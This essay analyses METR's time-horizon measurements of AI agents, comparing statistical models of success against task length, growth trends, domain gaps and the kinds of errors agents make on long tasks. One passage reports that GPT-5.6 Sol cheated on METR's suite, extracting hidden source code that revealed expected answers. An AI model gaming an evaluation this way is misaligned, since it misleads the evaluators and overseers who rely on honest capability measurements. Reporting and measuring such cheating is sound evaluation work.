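In his model, the task draws a number of random difficulties, one for each unit of its length, and the agent draws random numbers from the same distribution, more of them if it is more capable. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Let the task have *n<sub>T</sub>* draws and the agent *n<sub>M</sub>*. All the draws come from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest overall, and the chance that the highest belongs to the agent is its share of the draws:

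$$P = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T} = \frac{h}{h + t}$$

The second form assumes that the number of task draws is proportional to human time. The odds of success are then *h* to *t*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The Bradley–Terry score in Hilton's title works the same way, since the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their scores. For a task twice as long as the horizon, this form gives a one in three chance of success, compared with one in four in Ord's original model.

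Hilton's formula is METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed at 1 (per unit of natural logarithm), so like Ord's, it has only one adjustable number. He tested the prediction by using METR's code to fit slopes for 14 models. They ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were a little under 1, which he said was expected if human time is a noisy measure of the number of draws. The slope for humans was 0.56.

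Hilton accepts that neither model is quite right. Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face the subtasks one by one, each with its own random chance of success. Ord's model would be the limiting case in which all the subtasks are equally hard, and in another limiting case the hardest subtask would decide the result.

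Hilton's model draws the subtasks of long and short tasks from the same distribution. A long task contains harder subtasks than a short one only because it has more of them, so a large enough collection of short tasks would include equally hard subtasks. In this model, longer tasks are therefore harder, but they don't require any ability specific to long tasks.

### What the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons can reveal

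The three models give different ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. In Ord's original model, the ratio is ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1. In Hilton's model, it is 4, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1. In the Weibull model, it is Ord's ratio raised to the power 1/*k*, which is about 6.6 when the shape parameter *k* is 0.6.

| Model | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
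|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 | 84% | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 3.5 | 82% | 9% |
| Hardest subtask | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 6.6 | 74% | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 (human estimate) | 21 | 66% | 31% |

Kwa and colleagues measured a factor of about five, which lies between Hilton's prediction and that of the Weibull curve with shape 0.6. A Weibull curve with shape 0.7 would match the measured factor, while constant hazard fits it worst.

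I would be tempted to rank the models by this if the ratio were a direct measurement, but it isn't.

METR reads both horizons off the same fitted logistic curve, so the ratio between them depends only on that curve's slope. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR reported that until that month it had fitted its curves with a penalty that made every one slightly too shallow. A shallower curve gives a larger ratio, so the 2025 figure of 5 is probably somewhat too high, and the true value is probably closer to Hilton's 4.

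The note also shows how much the ratio can vary for a single model. METR's standard curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. When METR gave all models one shared slope, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was about 5. In another test, METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, and the ratio dropped to about 4.

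The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent occasionally fails one, the fit can account for the failure only by flattening the whole curve. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore change how fast success appears to decline on tasks that take many hours.

### What a falling hazard proves

The fits behind Hamilton's result compare success on tasks of different lengths and don't use the point in a run at which the agent went wrong. The "hazard at two hours" is calculated from how much lower success is on tasks slightly longer than two hours. So although the result seems to imply that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, the fits can't establish that.

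A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if no individual task has one. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1 an hour. The average hazard at length *t*, weighted by the runs that have not yet failed, is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-0.1t} + 1 \cdot e^{-t}}{e^{-0.1t} + e^{-t}}$$

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Average hazard per hour |
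|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.10 |

After two hours, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so about 86% of the surviving runs are on easy ones. The average hazard has therefore fallen from 0.55 to about 0.23, even though the agent has not become more careful or learned anything.

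Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote about some tasks being easier than others per unit of time. Zhao has since shown that a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, and any logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope of 1 or less. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but the rates varied widely between tasks, a Weibull fit gave a shape of about 0.53, lower than the value Ord gives for real models.

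Hilton's hardest-subtask model is a mixture of this sort. If the agent's highest draw is fixed, each of the task's draws has the same chance of falling below it, so the hazard is constant. Averaging over the possible values of the agent's highest draw gives a success probability of *h*/(*h* + *t*), whose hazard is 1/(*h* + *t*) and falls as *t* grows.

The argument that persuaded Ord is also weaker than it looks, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks. A single mixture of easy and hard tasks could push every model's shape parameter below 1, so finding this result for every model is weaker evidence than finding it in independent samples.

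### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, two independent runs are as likely to both succeed as one run is to succeed on a task twice as long with the same hazard. The same holds for a mixture of such tasks, provided the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. So one can compare the rate at which both runs in a pair succeed with the success rate of single runs on longer tasks. If the two rates match when the longer tasks are less than twice as long, the hazard rises within a task. If they match only at more than twice the length, it falls.

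Zhao illustrates the test with three cases that have the same single-run curve, with a slope of 0.8. On tasks at the 50% horizon, two runs both succeed about 36% of the time if the hazard within each task is constant, 43% if it has a Weibull shape of 2, and 33% if it has a shape of 0.8.

The test gave no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. None of Zhao's main analyses had a 95% interval entirely on the falling side. For the five strongest models in the older release of the data, the intervals lay entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times (runs launched together might share a technical fault, which would make their results agree too often). The newer release allowed this comparison for five strong models, and three gave the same result. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strong models in that release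 had an interval entirely on the rising side.

The test relies on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, including that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. It also treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer one. If the two differ, a "rising hazard" may mean only that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for humans. The same result would appear if agents compounded their own errors, or if long tasks demanded a skill the agents lack. Zhao's analysis therefore undermines the claim that hazards fall within a task, but it doesn't show which hypothesis is right.

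### The gap between people and models

The remaining difference is between the human shape parameter of 0.37 and the models' 0.6 to 0.9. It doesn't depend on the Weibull curve, since Hilton's logistic fits also give humans a lower slope (0.56) than every model. Ord still sees it as a sign of some important gap between people and agents. If people's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, they may have a skill for long tasks that agents lack.

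The human curve, however, combines many people, while each model has its own curve. Differences in ability therefore flatten the human curve, just as differences in task difficulty do. Suppose half the people have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have one of 27 minutes. Together they succeed on about 50% of 90-minute tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks. These rates match the figures Ord found unusual, even though every person in the example has a constant hazard.

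METR's payment scheme also distorted the human results. Kwa and colleagues designed it to produce successful runs, which they needed to time the tasks, but it encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Others lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for no clear reason. The group's 50% horizon, calculated as it would be for a model, was only about an hour and a half, even though people were paid for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. Quitting a 20-minute task for better-paid work counts as a failure but has little to do with how people handle long projects.

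The models' side of the comparison is also uncertain. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how well different curves predicted an agent's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's usual curve. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information, and this may fully explain Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5.

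Errors in measured and estimated task lengths also flatten the curves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Replacing the standard curve with reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curves differ even more far from the 50% point. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

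If better data confirmed the gap within individual tasks, it would count against the simplest form of emergent competence. Greater step accuracy lowers the hazard at every point in a task, and so does a higher but constant rate of repair. Both change the scale of the curve but not its shape. The gap would suggest that people have some further advantage, one that lowers their hazard as a task goes on. They might plan better, as the separate-skill hypothesis holds, or they might learn the code as they work and so make fewer mistakes.

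According to Ord, the shape of the models' curves has hardly changed as their horizons have grown, and the improvement has come from a lower hazard at all task lengths. The difference in shape between the human and model curves, whatever it measures, has not stopped the 50% horizon from rising. It is also weak evidence for a separate skill, because the human curve is pooled and distorted and the models' slopes are poorly constrained.

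## What the growth of time horizons shows

If long tasks fail because of unrepaired errors, horizons should grow as fast as developers reduce those errors. In the compounding model, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the rate of unrepaired errors per step, so halving that rate every four months doubles the horizon every four months. The emergent-competence hypothesis therefore predicts that horizons will grow smoothly and keep pace with gains on short tasks. The separate-skill hypothesis predicts that horizons will stall at the length where a missing skill starts to matter, even while short-task scores keep rising, and then jump once agents acquire the skill.

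Smooth growth is only weak evidence for emergent competence, because many skills could arrive one after another. Suppose agents need one new skill for tasks longer than an hour, another beyond two hours and another beyond four, and developers happen to supply one every four months. Each new skill would then double the horizon in a single step. METR's data could not reveal steps that small, because its estimates are too uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which is nearly two doublings wide. Growth data can still reveal a long stall or a large jump.

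### The record since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models, finding a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days since 2024. Two months later, METR corrected its curve fits, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so 89 days is probably a little too short. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January release, says growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, which means a doubling about every 3.6 months.

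*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons for several models, and the doubling times in the last column can be calculated from these horizons.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
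| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

(METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 comes from the older suite.)

Growth seems to stall early in the first interval. The horizon took 14 months to rise from 4 minutes to about 9, with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It then more than quadrupled in the next seven months. This is the closest the record comes to the pattern that the separate-skill hypothesis predicts. But the jump came with reasoning training, which also improved models' answers to short maths and coding problems, so the gain was not specific to long tasks.

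Opus 4.6 also looks like a jump, with twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. But Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon is exactly 3 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from just under six weeks to about eight months. The data are therefore consistent with either a slowdown or a very large jump.

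Forecasters who extrapolated the trend have still guessed too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take that estimate literally, but she concludes that her forecast was much too conservative.

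### The ceiling at 16 hours

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only about five of them. METR's progress report for February 2026 described the suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted on its measurements page that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

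Horizon estimates can be very unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores the runs with cheating. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of growth at four months per doubling, so the result is consistent with either a stall or a jump in horizons.

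METR has since relied more on other evidence. For its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a competition in AI research engineering and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated indirectly, from Anthropic's internal capability index, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to check this estimate against.

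On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes tasks much longer than those in the original suite, and some more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If growth on checkable tasks has continued at lengths the old suite barely covered, that is some evidence against an early stall, at least for those tasks.

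The growth of time horizons doesn't rule out a stall in skills that METR's original suite hardly tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences between the suite and real work that Kwa and colleagues acknowledged themselves. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no work with other agents, few penalise a mistake severely, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Managing time and computing power is one of the strongest candidates for a separate skill, and agents could lack it even while horizons on this suite kept doubling.

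The task suite also helps make the trend line straight. *How to game the METR plot* recovers the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without data on which tasks the model solved, and argues that the trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of a logistic curve. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, disagreed because other curves also produce an exponential trend. The employee said the horizon grows exponentially because task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. One reader pointed out that Opus 4.5's score of 75%, against 70% for GPT-5, translated into a horizon about twice as long.

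In the same post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and on none that take two to four, which looks like a missing skill. But the longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training models for such work. The drop may therefore come from the subject matter rather than the length of the tasks.

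### Different kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks in July 2025. Horizons in software, science questions and maths contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on tests of operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. These horizon lengths are now out of date, as software horizons were then about 100 minutes, a seventh of METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6.

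Uneven training is a better explanation for the gap in computer use than a lack of planning. Models were failing at tasks that take people a minute or two, and in one benchmark's own analysis, 75% of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. A general skill for long tasks should also carry over from one kind of work to another, so an agent that can plan two hours of programming should be able to plan two minutes of clicking.

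On questions about videos, by contrast, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 81.7% for videos shorter than two minutes to 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suggests that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video, so the extra length adds few chances to fail. This explanation fits the emergent-competence hypothesis, which holds that length matters only because longer tasks have more steps.

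More recent comparisons also show large gaps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on the company's own research succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates much longer horizons than METR does for software tasks that are easy to verify. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that a single curve fits the horizons on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, very well from June 2023 to February 2026, though language models estimated how long the tasks would take humans.

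METR's November results fit the uneven-training explanation too. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, and worst where success is hard to define. Models may well lack judgment, but short tasks, such as rating a philosophical argument, need it too.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Time horizons could be growing on benchmarks but stalled in real work. In September, OpenAI (2026) published data on how its researchers use coding agents. The writer Ramez Naam read the data as showing an 80% horizon that stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. His November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gave 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

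Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of this gap arises because METR's task lengths come from people new to the project. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. METR's 80% horizons are also uncertain. Moss's reanalysis found that they were about ten times too high, but a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got values about twice METR's.

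In OpenAI's data, the estimated success rate rose from March to October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A flat horizon during those seven months of new models would look like a stall despite this progress on long tasks. One can draw a logistic curve through the two points for each month, placing them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

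| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values require extrapolating from two points to task lengths far below two hours, so they may be close to Naam's figures only by luck. Still, his short, slow-growing horizon is compatible with rapid gains on long tasks.

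A missing long-task skill should have the opposite effect, holding back success on long tasks while success on short ones improves. The simplest version of emergent competence also fits these data poorly, because it predicts that long-task gains follow from short-task gains. Agents may have learned something that helps mainly on long tasks, which would fit the separate-skill hypothesis, or their remaining failures on short tasks may have little to do with ability. If 15% of the requests were impossible to satisfy as written, success would never exceed 85%. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would then fall from a fifth of the 50% point on the underlying curve to about a twenty-fifth. That could explain why the 80% horizon is so short. Its slow growth would also require that the share of bad requests rose, or that researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved.

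### Four curves through the same data

Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested whether the data on METR's current suite show the shape of growth in time horizons. It uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, so if ability grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. Moss compared this straight line with an accelerating quadratic curve, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off.

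All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Shape of ability over time | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
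| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than such a curve, but that was before most of the recent acceleration. METR staff suggested that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the curves' scores were even closer together, although these models put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fitted well.

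The S-curve matters most for the separate-skill hypothesis because it describes a stall that has not yet happened. METR's data rule out neither the S-curve nor the acceleration that the meta-skill argument predicts.

### How much depends on the next doubling

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend to predict when AI will automate coding. The model allows for slower growth in inputs such as computing power and for AI systems that speed up AI research. A separate parameter, *d*, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. When progress is steady, the horizon grows exponentially if *d* is 1 and superexponentially if *d* is below 1.

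When progress is steady and the next doubling takes time *T*, the one after that takes *dT*, then *d*²*T*, and so on. The total for *n* doublings is

$$T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

or simply *nT* if *d* is 1. If *d* is below 1, the total never exceeds *T*/(1 − *d*), so the horizon becomes infinite by a fixed date. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time.

| *d* | Five doublings (about two work-months) | Ten doublings (about six work-years) | Twenty doublings (about 6,000 work-years) | Infinite horizon |
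|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 months | 21 months | 26 months | 27 months |
| 0.92 | 17 months | 28 months | 41 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months | Never |
| 1.08 | 23 months | 58 months | 183 months | Never |

With a *d* of 0.92, five doublings finish only three months sooner than they would under exponential growth. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans about 15 months of growth, so *d* is very hard to estimate from the horizons measured so far. Yet the long-range forecast depends mainly on *d*. With the model's default settings, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce superintelligence in December 2027, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 delays it to November 2034.

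### Is faster growth built in?

The AI Futures Project chose a superexponential default because it expects AI systems eventually to outperform humans at every task length, and it infers that the time horizon must at some point become infinite. But METR defines the horizon by the system's own success rate, and people also fail more often on longer tasks, so a system could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon. The argument also depends on such systems coming from the current trajectory. If exponential growth can't produce them in a reasonable time, that may be a reason to doubt that they are coming soon.

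A further obstacle is Lifland's reason for doubting infinite horizons, which is that success keeps falling as the chances of failure multiply. Whether it does depends on how the task is scored. Suppose an agent must build a video game with thousands of levels and gets 95% of them right. It fails if every level has to work but passes if 80% is enough, however many levels there are.

The other main argument is the meta-skill account's claim that long tasks require few skills beyond those an agent already has. This claim requires growth in time horizons to accelerate for a period, but does not require the horizon to become infinite. The shorter doubling times since 2024 are what it would predict, though they have other possible causes. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand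 so quickly.

AI systems may also be speeding up their own development. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's view that AI, rather than faster growth in training compute, caused most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. On either account, the doublings come faster because more work goes into them, whereas inherent superexponential growth requires each doubling to need less work.

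The Anthropic data also show that gaps in the record can create an apparent jump. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. With the unreleased models that METR included, the jump looks like part of a steady acceleration.

Measuring horizons against general capability instead of calendar time would remove some of these rival causes. Naam describes a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If doublings got easier as horizons grew, later ones should take fewer points. A steady five points would suggest that horizons follow general ability, as emergent competence predicts. However, the comparison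 would mean little unless the index excluded long tasks.

Superexponential growth could also occur in some fields but not others. Projects inside AI companies probably seldom last much more than a year, because the technology changes quickly, and they may be easier than most work to split into shorter pieces. An agent that could handle a few weeks of such a project might then need little more skill to handle all of it.

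### What to look for beyond 16 hours

Longer tasks will help decide the question only if they differ from shorter ones in length alone. Suppose they do, the best agent has a 16-hour horizon, and over the next year developers cut its rate of unrepaired errors on one-hour tasks to an eighth of its current level. Emergent competence predicts a horizon of roughly 128 hours. A horizon still near 16 hours would favour the separate-skill hypothesis, and so would a later jump past 100 hours without a matching fall in short-task errors. Emergent competence can also explain horizon growth that accelerates without a stall, provided short-task errors are falling faster too. If they aren't, the meta-skill argument explains the acceleration better.

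## What kinds of errors agents make on long tasks

If long tasks need no skills of their own, agents should fail them through the same kinds of mistakes they make on short ones, such as misreading an output or mistyping a command, but make more of them. If long tasks do need their own skills, new kinds of failure should appear as tasks get longer, such as dividing the work badly, losing sight of the goal, misusing time or stopping too early.

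To see what "the same slips" implies, suppose that at every step an agent has a 0.9% chance of a fatal slip and a 0.1% chance of a fatal planning mistake. It fails about 10% of 10-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks, but planning mistakes cause a tenth of the failures at both lengths. With constant rates per step of *a* for slips and *b* for planning mistakes, planning's share of the failures is

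$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

however many steps there are. If the share grows with length, that counts against the simplest version of emergent competence, as long as the failure in question can also happen on short tasks. An agent can't overflow its context window in two minutes, so failures of that kind must become more common with length whether or not the agent lacks a skill.

### A long task that needs no planning

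In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues test models on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 20 and "chair" is −5, the right answers after those two words are 20 and 15. Because the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs and the sequence of words is the plan, the model only has to carry out the plan, which they call execution.

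The experiment tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, all instructed to answer without thinking first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would fall below 50% only if it got fewer than about 95.5% of its turns right.

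Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though extra knowledge could not have helped them and most of the smaller models were already nearly perfect on the first turn. Models also did much better when they had to either look up numbers or add them, but not both.

The paper was partly a reply to Shojaee and colleagues, who had claimed that reasoning models give only an illusion of thinking because they eventually fail when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues answer that the models in those tests follow the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they must know the plan. The running-sum task supports this reply because models can fail it when it is long, even though it involves no planning. It doesn't show how often agents fail at planning, because the model never has to choose a word, order the work or decide when to stop. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their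 task necessary but not sufficient for executing long tasks in the real world.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing context or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then tested the model at turn 100. They graded only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an answer could still count as correct after a wrong total.

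Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning and suggests that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Making the models bigger prevented only the decline caused by length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse when it did.

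Thinking removed self-conditioning in this task. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task, not for continuing the text plausibly. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context, so the model works on each turn afresh.

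Simpler remedies worked less well. Models that wrote out their reasoning only when prompted were still more likely to make errors after seeing their earlier ones. When the prompt told models to recheck their earlier totals, Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only because the last total contains everything the next turn needs, which is rarely true of a software project.

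Thinking also let models do far more within a single turn. When a prompt listed many words, large models that answered directly could add up no more than six with 80% accuracy. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores date from 2025 and don't measure today's best models, but the gap between six and 2,176 shows how much of the weakness came from answering without thinking.

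Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for current agents than the original result suggests. There is some evidence of it in more realistic work, from annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). These estimates don't show that earlier mistakes caused later ones, because the researchers planted no errors in these runs and an agent that can't do a task will also repeat itself.

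### Errors that rise within a run, hazards that fall across tasks

The compounding formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, so a rising error rate is evidence against it. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of first turns, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each turn. Its 50% horizon is about 29 turns, whereas the formula gives 69 when applied to the first-turn error rate.

Self-conditioning can't be what shortens the horizon in the running-sum task, though, because a run there fails at the first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to copy. Only the length of the context can make the first mistake more likely. In tasks where one error doesn't mean failure, which include most real work, self-conditioning mainly threatens error recovery. An agent with one mistake in its context becomes more likely to make a second, and may use up its chances of repairing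 either.

A rising error rate can be consistent with the falling hazard in Hamilton's fits, because those fits compare different tasks. In the earlier mixture, easy and hard tasks had hazards of 0.1 and 1 an hour. If each hazard grows by a tenth of its starting value every hour, every task's hazard is 40% higher after four hours. But the average hazard among the surviving runs has fallen from 0.55 to about 0.16, because almost all the runs on hard tasks have already failed.

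Zhao's test on repeated runs showed some signs of a rising hazard within tasks among strong models. If those models behave like the thinking versions of Qwen3, self-conditioning is an unlikely cause of the rise.

### Sorting failed runs by cause

The running-sum task can't reveal bad plans or lost goals, so finding those errors requires reading what agents did in open-ended tasks. Kwa and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2025, sorting 31 failed GPT-4 runs and 32 failed o1 runs by cause. More than a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, but only two of o1's did. Giving up too early caused half of o1's failures and a quarter of GPT-4's.

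The separate-skill hypothesis predicts failures such as giving up early. But Kwa and colleagues noted that o1 may have given up more often because the tasks it failed were harder. Their comparison was also between two models, both now obsolete, rather than between short and long tasks.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied task length by taking short tasks that agents could do and either inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. The tasks involved browsing the web, running operating-system commands, querying databases and moving a pair of simulated robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 1,995 of 3,132 runs, and a language model sorted the failures into seven categories.

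| Kind of work | Runs | Success rate | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40% | 37% |
| Web | 767 | 24% | 75% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42% | 95% |
| Databases | 84 | 37% | 79% |

Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Claude's next largest category was failing to notice or cope with changes in the environment, at 33%. GPT-5-mini's was running out of memory, which caused 18% of its failures but only 2% of Claude's.

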